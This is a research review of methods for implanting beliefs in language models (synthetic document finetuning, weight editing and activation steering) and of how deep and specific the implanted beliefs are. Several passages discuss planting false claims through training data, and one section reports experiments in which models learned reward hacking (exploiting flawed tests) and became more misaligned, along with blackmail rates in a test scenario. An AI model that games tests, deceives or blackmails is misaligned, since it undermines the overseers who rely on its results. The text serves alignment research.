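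Repeating the same documents can partly substitute for writing new ones. When the number of training steps was held constant, models could learn the more plausible claims from far fewer documents, each repeated many times. For one egregious claim, though, reducing the number of documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered the belief rate on open questions from 80% to 50%. Lucassen's honey model was trained on each of its documents three times, and its scores were roughly in line with earlier results for egregious claims.

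Adding a persuasive prompt is less useful. When Slocum and colleagues also gave SDF models their most convincing system prompt, belief rose slightly for subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff, but fell significantly for egregious ones. They don't explain the fall. Perhaps an insistent prompt makes the model treat the claim as an instruction or as open to dispute.

Factors other than low plausibility can also hinder a belief. When users challenged Sutradhar and Roger's prompt-conditioned models, both egregious claims and claims about events after the cutoff were weak points, even though the post-cutoff claims contradicted nothing the models knew.

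### Credible sources and realistic documents

Earlier research had suggested that models might learn during training to give more weight to claims from respected sources than to claims from anonymous ones, so Slocum and colleagues rewrote their finished documents in several ways. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another attributed them to believable invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations and signs of authority. These changes made no clear difference to belief.

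Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered some scores, especially on Context Comparison. The descriptions in that test are highly technical, so the plainer documents may have prepared the model less well for it. The rewriting also made many documents more generic, which makes it hard to isolate the cause.

The realism of the synthetic documents also mattered little. The unaltered Llama model rated the documents for most claims as obviously machine-generated, yet training on them still changed its beliefs. After training, models rated the documents about their own claim as more realistic than before. For some plausible claims, including the one about the Kansas amendment, they rated these documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages. A model's realism ratings seem to result from its new belief rather than determine whether it forms one.

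Giving a model information about synthetic document finetuning (SDF) did not reduce its belief in claims implanted with SDF. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post that described SDF, and then used SDF on it. In a separate test, they put the post in the prompt of a model that had already been trained with SDF.

### Documents that deny their own content

Slocum and colleagues tested explicit disclaimers by putting a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false story and identified which parts were untrue. Both versions reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones.

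Making the warning more conspicuous did not change this. A version that announced a fake document from "Makebelievistan" also lowered belief only in egregious claims. The same happened when the researchers trained on conversations with the warning in either the user's message or the assistant's reply. Only instructions to pretend, discussed earlier, had a much broader effect.

When Slocum and colleagues showed the models the documents in a prompt and asked directly whether they were trustworthy, the models easily found the disclaimer and recognised that the content was false. The same disclaimer did little to stop the models from learning the claim when they trained on the documents.

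*Negation Neglect* (Mayne and colleagues, 2026) examines how the form of a denial affects belief rates. The table gives the averages from a summary of the study and illustrates each kind of document with the cake claim.

| Training documents | Illustration | Average belief rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Cakes bake at 450°F. | 92.4% |
| Call the claim false | The following is false. Cakes bake at 450°F. | 88.6% |
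| Supply the correction | Cakes bake at 450°F. In fact, they bake at 350°F. | 39.9% |
| Negation inside the sentence | Cakes do not bake at 450°F. | Near zero |

Calling the claim false lowered the average rate of belief by less than four percentage points, which is consistent with the weak effect of disclaimers on plausible claims in the earlier tests. Supplying the correction in the documents lowered it much more, but the rate remained substantial.

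### Why a denial may have so little effect

The training objective suggests an explanation for the order of these results. Suppose that a disclaimer *D* comes before the words "preheat the oven to 450°F". The loss for the temperature is

−ln p("450" | D, preceding text).

The model can reduce this loss by making "450" more probable only after the disclaimer, or by making it more probable in any text about cakes. Both work equally well on the training documents, so training does not penalise the more general change. A correction adds some pressure against "450", because the model must also learn to predict "350". When the negation is inside the sentence, the model has no unqualified assertion of the false claim to learn.

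Slocum and colleagues leave open whether the models fail to use their understanding of the disclaimer during training, or use it and absorb the content anyway. Testing the finished model can't easily separate these possibilities. Before training, researchers could measure the model's activations on the false sentences as it processes the disclaimed documents. If the model represented the sentences as false then and still came to believe them after training, a failure to notice the denial would not explain the belief.

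Language models have trouble with negation even without any training on the claim. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested recent models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37% to 71% of cases, the models gave the same answer as they did without the "not" ("Madrid" in this example). Yoon and colleagues traced successful negation to parts of the network that suppress the original answer and promote another from the same category, such as "Paris". This process operates while the model is choosing an answer, whereas a disclaimer at the top of a document would have to keep influencing the model through hundreds of tokens of confident prose.

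The small effect on plausible claims may also be partly a ceiling effect. In the simple model of revision, suppose a disclaimer halves the value of the evidence, from 8 to 4.

| Starting probability | After full evidence | After half the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | almost 100% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 75% | 5% |

The discount is the same in both rows, but it is barely visible for the plausible claim and decisive for the implausible one. Models might therefore take some account of disclaimers for every kind of claim, but training on 40,000 documents could hide the effect for all but the egregious ones. Repeating the experiment with about 2,000 documents, where belief is only starting to emerge, would test this.

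### Whether a belief must answer to evidence

A person who reads "everything below is false" and then believes what follows has ignored the best available evidence about it. One might conclude that a state formed this way in these experiments can't be a belief, however well the model uses it afterwards.

Many philosophers hold that beliefs must respond to evidence. Helton (2020), in *If You Can’t Change What You Believe, You Don’t Believe It*, argues that anyone who has a belief must be able to revise it in response to strong contrary evidence, using the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have. This is because people with such evidence are rationally obliged to revise the belief, and they can be obliged in this way only if they are able to do it. On this view, a state that its owner can't revise is something else, such as a supposition or a pretence.

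Helton's condition applies to revising beliefs, not to forming them. One could argue in parallel that people ought to form beliefs only on good evidence, and so must be able to. Helton rejects this argument because there is some psychological evidence that people automatically believe whatever they consider, whether or not it is well supported. If they do, a condition on formation could imply that people have few beliefs or none. So if a model ignores a disclaimer during training, the resulting state can still count as a belief on Helton's view.

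Language models learn ordinary facts through the same kind of training as implanted claims, by learning to predict text. If ignoring a source's denial ruled out belief in the 450°F claim, it might also rule out belief that Paris is in France, since the model may have learned both with little regard for who was speaking. Pretraining is more reliable for ordinary facts because the text is mostly accurate about them, even if the model does not assess each source. But that reliability comes from the text that developers supply, not from anything the model does with it.

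It is harder to say whether an SDF model can revise the claim later. In the tests with search results, a detailed contrary source often made it return to the reference fact. That looks like the ability Helton requires, but the weights stay the same, so the next conversation starts with the implanted claim again. Further training could remove the claim permanently, but Helton requires the subject to do the revising, even if not voluntarily, and training is something developers do to a model. The claim therefore meets the condition if the believer is the model within a conversation, but if the believer is the set of weights, neither the claim nor any fact learned in pretraining meets it.

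Flores's *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?* reaches a similar condition from a different starting point. It argues that we call something a belief partly to tell others that they can try to change it with evidence rather than pressure or emotional appeals. Belief therefore requires a capacity to respond rationally to evidence, though distraction, social pressure or a wish to keep the belief can sometimes block that capacity. A model that recognises a disclaimer in conversation but learns the disclaimed claim in training might likewise have the capacity but fail to use it in training. Researchers would need to show that the model can use the disclaimer to correct this particular claim, not merely that it can understand disclaimers in general. They could test this by showing the trained model its own training documents, warnings included, and asking about the claim again.

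On the opposing view, a state is a belief because of the role it plays, whatever its origin and however resistant it is to evidence. Helton considers the objection that people may sincerely endorse an unrevisable state, rely on it when they act and draw many inferences from it, and that such a state seems to be a belief. Helton accepts that the revisability view does not count these states as beliefs and argues that this is the right result.

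Clinical delusions are the usual test case, because patients often keep them despite direct counter-evidence. *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness* (Flores, 2021) explains that some philosophers classify delusions as beliefs and conclude that belief does not have to respond to evidence. *The Causal Role Argument* (Miyazono and Bortolotti, 2014) describes the main argument against counting delusions as beliefs, that they do not play the causal role of beliefs, and finds it "at best, wanting". Deciding by causal role would therefore not settle every case, since people can disagree about how much of that role a state must play.

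A claim about the Kansas amendment that a model learned from disclaimed documents could satisfy both views if the model uses it widely and gives it up when shown good evidence. The views would disagree about a claim that the model used just as widely but kept regardless of the evidence. An account based on role could call it a deep belief, while Helton would say it was not a belief at all.

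## Sparing other beliefs and guiding later learning

The theory of belief revision implies two requirements that the usual tests of belief depth leave out. The first is specificity: acquiring a belief should leave unrelated beliefs unchanged. If a model comes to accept every odd claim a user mentions, it accepts the 450°F claim because its judgement has deteriorated, not because it has formed a new belief about cakes. Second, a belief should influence what its holder concludes from later experience. When a cake comes out burnt, a cook who trusts 450°F will suspect the tin or the timing, while a cook who trusts 350°F will suspect the oven setting.

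### Salience and its remedies

SDF can make a model bring up the implanted subject where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had done very well in trials and won unanimous approval in the United States. They then asked the model for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, for an account of how regulators assess drugs for rare diseases, and for advice on choosing a career in healthcare policy. In the published examples, the model mentioned Relyvrio in all three answers. The score counted any mention, whether or not it fitted the false claim, so it measures how prominent the subject is and not what the model believes about it.

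The researchers also told trained models that they had recently been fine-tuned on false information and asked them what it was about. In other conversations, they described the information as true. The models named the implanted subject about equally often in both cases. A model that internally represented the claim as false should have named it more often when asked for a falsehood, so these answers probably reflect the subject's salience rather than a judgement about truth.

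Narrow training leaves traces in activations on unrelated text because it gives the model a constant bias towards the subject of the documents. The same bias probably causes salience. The masked tag and the added web documents both counteract it. They worked best together, although the models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the unaltered model did.

Other remedies had larger drawbacks. Training on 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 greatly reduced salience but also weakened the belief. When Slocum and colleagues trained the model to predict the tag as well as read it, belief fell on some of the harder tests. They also penalised a small model for departing from its original predictions on web text, but this helped only when the penalty was very large, and it worked less well than the tag.

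High salience is compatible with belief, but it can inflate scores on tests of generality, because a model that mentions Relyvrio everywhere will also mention it where the judge is looking for it. Reporting how often the model cites the claim in irrelevant answers would show how much of its apparent use is indiscriminate.

### Reality drift

A more serious failure of specificity is that training can change the model's beliefs about things the documents never mention. Synthetic documents often invent companies, people and products that the model is supposed to learn are real. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* that the model also starts to treat unrelated fictional and made-up things as real, which they call reality drift.

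They measured it by having the model complete sentences such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is". Tavoxidine is a made-up name. The model's belief that an entity *e* is real is

b(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional)),

averaged over several wordings and system prompts, with an adjustment for the length of the answers. Subtracting the average for made-up things from the average for real ones, such as penicillin, gives a gap of 100 points for a model that separates them perfectly. Reality drift is the amount by which training reduces this gap.

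The main experiments used the post-trained version of Qwen3-14B, trained further on documents about an AI model with one of four unusual habits, such as promoting itself or giving great weight to animal welfare. On average, the gap fell from 87.4 points to 31.4. The model's probability that Harry Potter is real also rose from 1% to 55%, and its probability that the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, is real rose from 3% to 53%.

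Training raised belief in the entities in the documents from 25.1% to 95.1%, a gain of 70 points, but it also raised belief in made-up entities that the documents never mentioned from about 6% to 58.8%, a gain of about 53. Subtracting the second gain from the first suggests that only about 17 points were specific to what the model had been taught. This estimate is crude because scores can't exceed 100, but it shows why a test of belief in an invented entity needs a comparison with other invented entities.

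The average score for real things fell slightly, from about 93% to 90%, which suggests that the model had not merely acquired a preference for the word "real". Such a preference would also narrow the gap, because real things already score near 100 and have little room to rise, but it should still push their scores up. Linear probes also showed less separation after training, 9.7 points compared with 30.0, though most of that change came from real things looking less real rather than made-up things looking more real. Both measures indicate that the distinction had blurred, but they differ on which group shifted more.

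Implanting ordinary false facts does less damage. Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on five such claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and the gap fell from 87.3 points to 67.4. The training data included 5,000 ordinary documents and 5,000 conversations for every 10,000 synthetic documents, which may have limited the drift. In the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, training on documents about animal welfare reduced the gap only from 83.8 to 77.0, though this was a single training run.

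Sutradhar and Roger independently found the same effect in their 25 versions of Qwen3-8B, each trained on one false fact. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap in confidence between real and invented things fell from 0.938 to 0.620. For famous fiction it fell only from 0.992 to 0.925, and confidence in real things did not fall. The models seem to have become more likely to accept invented things as real mainly when the names were unfamiliar. For the prompt-conditioned model, which was trained to accept facts placed in a tag, the gap was still 0.842. Its training included ordinary requests answered as the original model would answer them, which may have protected it.

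Preferences can lose their coherence as well. Nutter and colleagues had models choose between pairs drawn from 500 items and estimated the probability P(x ≻ y) that the model prefers *x* to *y*. They then averaged

|2P(x ≻ y) − 1|

over the pairs. A model that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always makes the same choice scores 1. The measure ignores which item the model prefers, so a model can change its tastes without losing points. On a scale of 0 to 100, Qwen3-14B fell from 65.3 to 33.4 after training on the documents about habits. After training on the false facts it fell to 30.6, and its score on a difficult science test dropped from 62.1% to 29.7%. Sutradhar and Roger saw no clear loss of ability on three benchmarks, so damage on this scale is not an inevitable cost of implanting a claim.

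### Grafting the update onto a finished model

Much of the damage seems to come from when the training takes place. Researchers usually apply SDF after post-training, which turns a pretrained base model into an assistant. Nutter and colleagues suspected that learning from documents at that point interferes with what the model learned in post-training. Their alternative, grafting, trains the base model on the documents and then adds the resulting change to the assistant.

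If θ_base and θ_post are the weights before and after post-training, and Δ is the change that the documents produce in the base model, the grafted weights are

θ_graft = θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base).

The right-hand side is the base model plus two separately learned changes, one from the documents and one from post-training. Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the base model and 1.3 in the assistant. If training the base model on the documents moves the weight to 1.2, grafting adds the 0.2 difference to the assistant's 1.3 and gives 1.5. The two changes may not work well together, so researchers have to test the result.

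The table compares grafting with ordinary SDF on the documents about habits. All figures are on a scale of 0 to 100. "Expressed behaviour" is a judge's score for how clearly the model shows the habit across 200 suitable requests.

| Model | Belief in the documents' entities | Gap between real and made-up | Preference coherence | Expressed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, unaltered | 25.1 | 87.4 | 65.3 | 24.5 |
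| Qwen3-14B, SDF | 95.1 | 31.4 | 33.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, grafted | 98.1 | 69.7 | 44.5 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, unaltered | 38.5 | 78.0 | 84.8 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, SDF | 94.8 | 22.6 | 41.6 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, grafted | 97.8 | 66.1 | 73.3 | 42.5 |

Grafting preserved most of the gap between real and made-up things, but it produced less of the expressed behaviour than ordinary SDF did, by 7.3 points on Qwen and 32.1 points on Llama. The grafted Llama model showed only about a third of the increase that ordinary SDF produced, yet its confidence that the documents' entities existed was just as high. A model can evidently accept the world that the documents describe without behaving like the AI model in them. A further round of training on conversations reduced Llama's shortfall to 2.1 points.

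To test whether grafting did less damage because it was a weaker intervention, Nutter and colleagues also compared models in which the false facts had taken hold about equally. They stopped ordinary SDF early, when its belief rate was 84.2%, close to the grafted model's 81.8%. The gap between real and made-up things was 60.3 points with ordinary SDF and 80.5 with grafting, so less training does not explain why grafting does less harm.

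An experiment with OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, supports the post-training explanation. Updates learned before instruction tuning, the first stage of post-training, preserved nearly all of the gap in the final model. Updates learned at any later stage reduced the gap by 23 to 30 points.

Nutter and colleagues also trained a base version of Qwen3-14B on the documents and then post-trained it themselves. This model believed in the documents' entities as firmly as the SDF and grafted versions did, but it believed in unrelated made-up things only 5 points more than a control model did. Reality drift is therefore not necessary for a model to believe in something invented. Their post-training used only 200,000 examples, far fewer than a commercial developer would use, so the result may not carry over to commercial models.

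The masked tag also helps. Adding it to ordinary SDF on Qwen3-14B lowered belief in made-up things from 58.8% to 27.7%, belief in known fiction from 51.7% to 25.7%, and expressed behaviour by 12.8 points. Slocum and colleagues used both the tag and ordinary web text in their main models, which probably drifted less than the worst cases here. But they did not test for this drift, so nobody knows how much of those models' acceptance of implanted claims was specific to those claims.

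### Damage from repeated weight edits

Weight editing is meant to be specific, and a single edit usually disturbs little, but many edits made in sequence can damage the model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, applied 10,000 edits one after another to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. With both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the edits stopped working after about 2,000, and the model also lost the ability to tell positive sentences from negative ones. When the researchers computed all 10,000 edits together as one batch, the model still worked.

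The explanation is how the changes to the weights add up. In a simplified example, the matrix has one weight, every edit has the key 1 and asks for a change *r*, and the facts to be preserved contribute 1 to the denominator. MEMIT calculates each edit without regard to earlier ones, so each adds r/2. AlphaEdit includes earlier keys in the denominator, so edit number *t* adds r/(t + 1). A batch solution balances all *n* requests at once, so the total change is nr/(n + 1).

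| Calculation | Total change after 100 edits | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Each edit on its own | 50r | Linear |
| Earlier keys taken into account | about 4.2r | Logarithmic |
| All edits as one batch | about 0.99r | Bounded |

This is a worst case, in which all the edits push in the same direction. Liu and colleagues prove corresponding upper limits for full matrices. They also derive a way to apply edits one at a time that gives the batch result at every step, apart from rounding errors. Their limits explain why AlphaEdit lasts longer than MEMIT but don't predict how many edits it takes for a model to fail.

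The type of change matters as well as its size. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links a model's general abilities to the directions that its weight matrices amplify most. Repeated edits gradually disrupted these directions, and the model's abilities declined as this happened. Protecting the directions substantially preserved abilities through up to 20,000 edits. *HiEdit* (2026) describes another method, which kept Llama 3 close to its original performance on most general tasks after 10,000 edits. With the methods it was compared with, performance declined sharply after 5,000.

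Older methods can fail much sooner. In the medical tests of *Beyond Memorization* (2025), Llama models edited with MEMIT produced random punctuation and other nonsense within 100 successive edits, while AlphaEdit preserved most abilities. This matters for belief because implanting one story may take dozens of edits if its universe context is split into single claims.

For a single isolated fact, weight editing may well be more specific than SDF, even though SDF ranks higher on the other criteria. But an edit can be specific simply because it changes very little, since one that never affects the model's reasoning also leaves its other beliefs alone. Neither Nutter and colleagues nor Sutradhar and Roger ran the test with invented entities on edited models, so a direct comparison is still missing.

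### A belief meant to change the effect of training

It is harder to test how a belief influences later learning, because researchers have to train the model a second time and know what the belief should change. Jose and Stastny found a suitable case in reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in an automatic test instead of doing the task. Reinforcement learning on flawed tests rewards this behaviour, and models that learn it can become misaligned in unrelated situations, probably because pretraining links cheating with other bad conduct and learning to cheat strengthens that conduct too.

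Inoculation prompting can prevent this by adding a statement to the prompt during reinforcement learning that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still learns to exploit them, but it doesn't become more misaligned in general. The reward is the same with and without the statement, so the difference must come from how the prompt presents the behaviour. If a model already believed that exploiting flawed tests was acceptable, the same training should do equally little harm without the statement.

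To implant this belief, Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The synthetic documents described a world in which AI developers welcome such exploits because they reveal weaknesses that can then be fixed. These documents contained about 200 million tokens, ten times as many as Slocum and colleagues used for one fact.

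The model passed the usual tests of belief depth. It expressed the belief far more often than the unaltered model in direct questions, practical tasks and questions about consequences, and also under hostile instructions and in debate. It also rated examples of reward hacking more favourably, including some presented as its own. The scoring was stricter than in the earlier comparison because ambiguous answers were counted in the denominator, which lowered the belief rate.

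Both the trained and the unaltered model then went through reinforcement learning on coding problems with flawed tests, and both learned to exploit the flaws almost every time. Afterwards, the researchers scored each model's misalignment from 0 to 1 by averaging ten measures, covering deception, cooperation with harmful requests and willingness to act against people in simulated workplaces.

The documents did not protect the model. The four runs that started from the SDF model scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five that started from the unaltered model scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and only the actual division gives a difference this large, so p = 1/126, or about 0.008.

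Part of the difference existed before the reinforcement learning, because the documents alone had sharply raised the score on one of the workplace tests. Jose and Stastny therefore repeated the comparison without that test.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to exploit tests | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| SDF | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

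The effect of the implanted belief on later learning is the difference between the two increases:

0.134 − 0.033 = 0.101.

If the belief had worked like the inoculating prompt, this number would have been negative. Reinforcement learning on tests without flaws raised the SDF model's score only to 0.334, so most of its increase came from learning to exploit the tests rather than from further training itself.

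Inoculation prompts still worked on the SDF model, although one of the two was unreliable. A sentence in the prompt succeeded where training on 56,000 documents had failed, even though prompting usually produces shallower beliefs. The prompt had the advantage of being present in every training episode. The implanted belief had to influence learning without a reminder, but ordinary background beliefs have to do this too.

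### Documents that did steer later learning

Synthetic documents may still influence later training despite this failure. In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny used about 19,000 documents to teach the same model that AI systems that exploit tests also tend towards consequentialism, the view that an act's results make it right or wrong. They then trained the model to exploit tests and gave it a set of moral dilemmas.

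The model gave consequentialist reasons substantially more often after training on documents about the connection and then learning the behaviour through reinforcement learning. Neither the documents alone nor reinforcement learning on the unaltered model had this effect. The documents therefore influenced what the model learned from the later training, which is the second requirement for a belief.

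Jose and Stastny cite a similar result from another group, whose documents linked certain cheese preferences with pro-American values. Training a model to show one trait then brought out the other. In both cases, the model had not strongly associated the traits before. The documents about acceptable exploits, by contrast, had to overcome a link between cheating and misconduct that pretraining had presumably established. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add associations that guide later learning, but can't reliably override old ones at the scale they tested. They suggest the documents about exploits may even have strengthened the old link between reward hacking and misalignment.

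### Whether the failure counts against belief

A defender of SDF could reply that the failed experiment concerned a normative claim, "Exploiting flawed tests is acceptable", rather than an ordinary fact. A model could learn that developers in some imagined future welcome exploits without adopting their standards, just as a historian can describe an honour code without living by it. This explanation fits the documents, which report what institutions and researchers came to think. The model's favourable judgements of reward hacking fit it less well, because they suggest that the model had learned to endorse the standard and not only to report it.

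This reply also weakens the explanation based on old and new associations. The documents about consequentialism made a factual claim, that two traits are correlated, while the unsuccessful documents justified a practice. The experiments therefore differed in two respects, and either could explain the different results. To separate them, researchers could use factual documents to weaken an existing association, for example by reporting that systems that exploit tests are usually honest in other matters.

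Other evidence suggests that later training easily weakens implanted values. Nutter and colleagues examined a 120-billion-parameter model that another group had trained on documents expressing good values before post-training. That group reported that the documents reduced the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 19% to 0%. After instruction tuning, the rates were 31.5% with the documents and 37% without them, so most of the benefit was lost. Again the claims were about values, so the result does not show that an implanted fact would fade as quickly.

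The other main reply is that overriding an established association is much harder than adding a belief where there was none. SDF was already known to struggle with claims that contradict what a model has learned, so the result might be another case of low plausibility. But the models that had learned egregious claims usually showed weaknesses under scrutiny, whereas this one passed the tests and failed only after further training. Even if the reply explains the failure, the tests did not predict it. As Jose and Stastny acknowledge, the distinction between adding and overriding is also not clear-cut, because their documents did both. They added a link between exploiting tests and being helpful while trying to break the link between exploiting tests and misconduct.

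A more basic objection is that reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more probable rather than presenting evidence for a model to interpret, so perhaps we should not expect any belief to control the side effects. Someone who is paid to flatter customers may become insincere at home despite believing that flattery is harmless. However, the association learned in pretraining and the documents about consequentialism apparently did control the side effects. Since belief depth compares implanted propositions with what a model learned in pretraining, it is fair to expect a deep belief to have a similar influence.

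The experiment covers one model and one set of training problems, and general damage from SDF could have contributed to the result. The researchers used the masked tag and ordinary text, which should have limited reality drift, but they did not measure drift or preference coherence. Repeating the experiment with a grafted model would help separate that damage from the effect of the belief.

A test with a plain factual claim would avoid most of these disputes. Researchers could implant the 450°F claim in one copy of a model and leave another unaltered, then train both on kitchen diaries in which the cook burns cakes but names neither the temperature nor the cause. If the claim guides later learning, the first model should become more likely to blame the tin or the timing, and the second to blame an oven that was too hot. Repeating the test with an ordinary fact about bread would show how much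 influence to expect.

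## Activation steering judged by the same criteria

No published study appears to have tested a steered model on the full set of belief-depth tests. Slocum and colleagues left steering out of their comparison, and a year later Sutradhar and Roger did not list it in their survey of ways to implant a belief. Evidence on steering has to come from related work, including attempts to change single facts, experiments that steer a model's persona, and studies that find something like a steering vector inside fine-tuned models.

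### Truth directions and vectors for one claim

Shifting activations along a general truth direction, as Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark did in early experiments, pushes both the implanted claim and the reference fact towards "true". Suppose a model assigns odds of 1:99 to the implanted claim that cakes bake at 450°F and odds of 99:1 to the reference fact that they bake at 350°F. Adding ln 99 to both log-odds raises the implanted claim to even odds and the reference fact to 9,801:1, so the model would still choose 350°F.

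Later work casts doubt on whether general truth directions even make models more truthful. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* describes adding directions to the output of layer 15, including several for particular kinds of truth and one common to all of them. Most of the specific directions made the model more truthful, with an average gain of 0.05 on the study's measure. The general direction made it less truthful, and the direction derived from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) reduced truthfulness even more. The study concludes that a general direction may be good enough for monitoring a model, but that reliable intervention seems to need specific ones.

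### Editing single facts by steering

Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, used steering to change single facts, such as the name of the US president. For each edit, a language model writes about 100 paraphrases of the fact. For tests of logical implications it also writes prompts such as "The son of the US president is". The researchers record the final-layer activation at the end of each prompt. They then record it again after adding an instruction that makes the model give the new answer, for example by telling it to repeat a sentence that contains the answer. The last step is to fit a map from the old activations to the new ones:

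m(h) = Ah + (μₜ − Aμₛ).

Here μₛ is the average of the old activations and μₜ is the average of the new ones. The matrix *A* makes the spread of the old activations match that of the new ones. If *A* is the identity matrix, the map only adds the constant vector μₜ − μₛ, which is ordinary difference-of-means steering. During inference, the map applies only to prompts close enough to the ones it was built from.

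The table shows the percentage of answers from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that were correct given the edit. "Single vector" is a simpler method that adds the difference between the activations for a source prompt and a target prompt.

| Test | ROME | Single vector | SAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | 99.95 | 90.1 | 97.7 |
| Paraphrases | 68.2 | 33.7 | 82.0 |
| Further facts about the new answer | 27.5 | 9.6 | 44.3 |
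| Edited fact reached through another fact | 8.3 | 18.1 | 27.6 |
| Prompt that raises doubts | 1.3 | 82.7 | 92.0 |
| Prompt that suggests the old answer is right | 23.3 | 98.0 | 98.7 |

SAKE did better than ROME on everything except the edited prompt itself, with by far the largest differences on the two tests of doubt. Stating the new fact in the prompt helps models infer its consequences, but this method scored lowest on those two tests, at 0% and 4%.

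The single vector's results show why the doubt scores are poor evidence of belief. With the vector applied, the model gave the new answer 98% of the time when the prompt suggested the old one was right, but only about a third of the time when the question was reworded. A person who answered this way would not seem deeply convinced. SAKE's high scores also have a mechanical explanation, since its map acts in the final layer, after the model has processed the objection, and can convert the old answer into the new one whatever the objection said.

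To choose the layers more carefully, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, first measured how much each part of a model contributed to the new answer after a successful edit. Across four editing methods, attention in the middle and later layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and the small neural networks together suppressed the old one. Their method, MEGA, steers a range of those layers instead of only the last. It scored between 97% and 100% on the two doubt tests, but in Llama 2 it correctly answered only 7% of questions about further facts and 25% of those that reached the edited fact indirectly.

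When Cao and colleagues ran SAKE on 120 edits in Llama 2, it scored 13% on facts that should follow from the edits, whereas Scialanga and colleagues reported 44% on 885 edits. The different samples may explain part of the gap. Until someone reconciles the figures, the evidence that steered edits resist doubt is much stronger than the evidence that they produce the right consequences. Both groups tested only GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, which are small, old models.

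### Steering as a shift in the log-odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a theory of how steering combines with evidence in the prompt. They treat the model as weighing two hypotheses, a target concept and its absence. Examples in the prompt are evidence, and steering changes the prior probability. With the steering strength written as α, as before, their equation is

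ln(odds) = b + aα + γNˢ.

The constant *b* is the log-odds before any intervention, *a* is how strongly the vector affects them, and *N* is the number of examples in the prompt. The exponent *s* is less than 1, so each further example adds less than the one before. The function σ converts the log-odds to a probability. As steering strength increases steadily, the probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, changing little at first, then rising rapidly, then levelling off.

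Suppose the 450°F claim starts with odds of 1:99, and contrary evidence is 20 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true.

| Steering adds | Contrary evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 1:99 | 1% |
| ln 99 | No | 1:1 | 50% |
| 2 ln 99 | No | 99:1 | 99% |
| ln 99 | Yes | 1:20 | about 5% |
| 2 ln 99 | Yes | 99:20 | about 83% |

The same evidence subtracts ln 20 from the log-odds in both cases, but it lowers the probability by 45 percentage points in one and by 16 in the other. A steered answer can therefore look fragile or robust depending only on the steering strength.

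The equation also predicts how many examples a model needs before the target concept becomes the more probable one:

N\* = [−(b + aα)/γ]^(1/s).

With invented values of *b* = −4.6, γ = 1 and *s* = 0.5, an unsteered model needs about 21 examples. Steering that adds 2.3 to the log-odds, half of what the model lacks, reduces this to about 5.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the theory mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, using five datasets of yes-or-no questions. Each question asked whether the model would say a given statement, and each dataset represented a persona, such as a narcissist or someone who believes life has no meaning. The equation's predictions of the average probability of answers that matched the persona had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured values at steering strengths not used to fit it. The relationship no longer held at very high strengths. Steering usually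 worked in only one or a few layers, and in one other model it had no clear effect.

In this equation, *b* and aα have the same role. Nobody has tested the equation on factual claims, but if it held for them, contrary evidence would lower the probability of a claim that steering had raised to 99% just as readily as that of a claim that pretraining had left at 99%. By that measure, steering would not be shallow. The only task without personas required the model to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences. In the persona tasks, "belief" may mean only the probability that the model speaks as a certain character, since answering as a narcissist would is close to role-play.

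### How steering does on each criterion

Researchers have tested whether steered models draw consequences only by using encyclopaedia questions with short answers. SAKE's scores on these questions overstate how well the model infers consequences, because the training prompts included implications of each edit. Nobody has given a steered model open questions like the ones about bakery safety rules. Like an edited model, it would probably have to write down the temperature before it could reason from it.

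No experiment has tested whether a steered model acts on an implanted fact. These methods might fail such a test because of how they limit their effects. SAKE intervenes only if a prompt resembles paraphrases of the edited fact, and a request to program a smart oven might not. A looser threshold would catch more such requests but also change more answers to unrelated questions. Scialanga and colleagues observed this trade-off between paraphrases and unrelated prompts. A vector applied without a threshold would affect the oven program, but it would also affect programs that the fact has no bearing on, such as one for bread.

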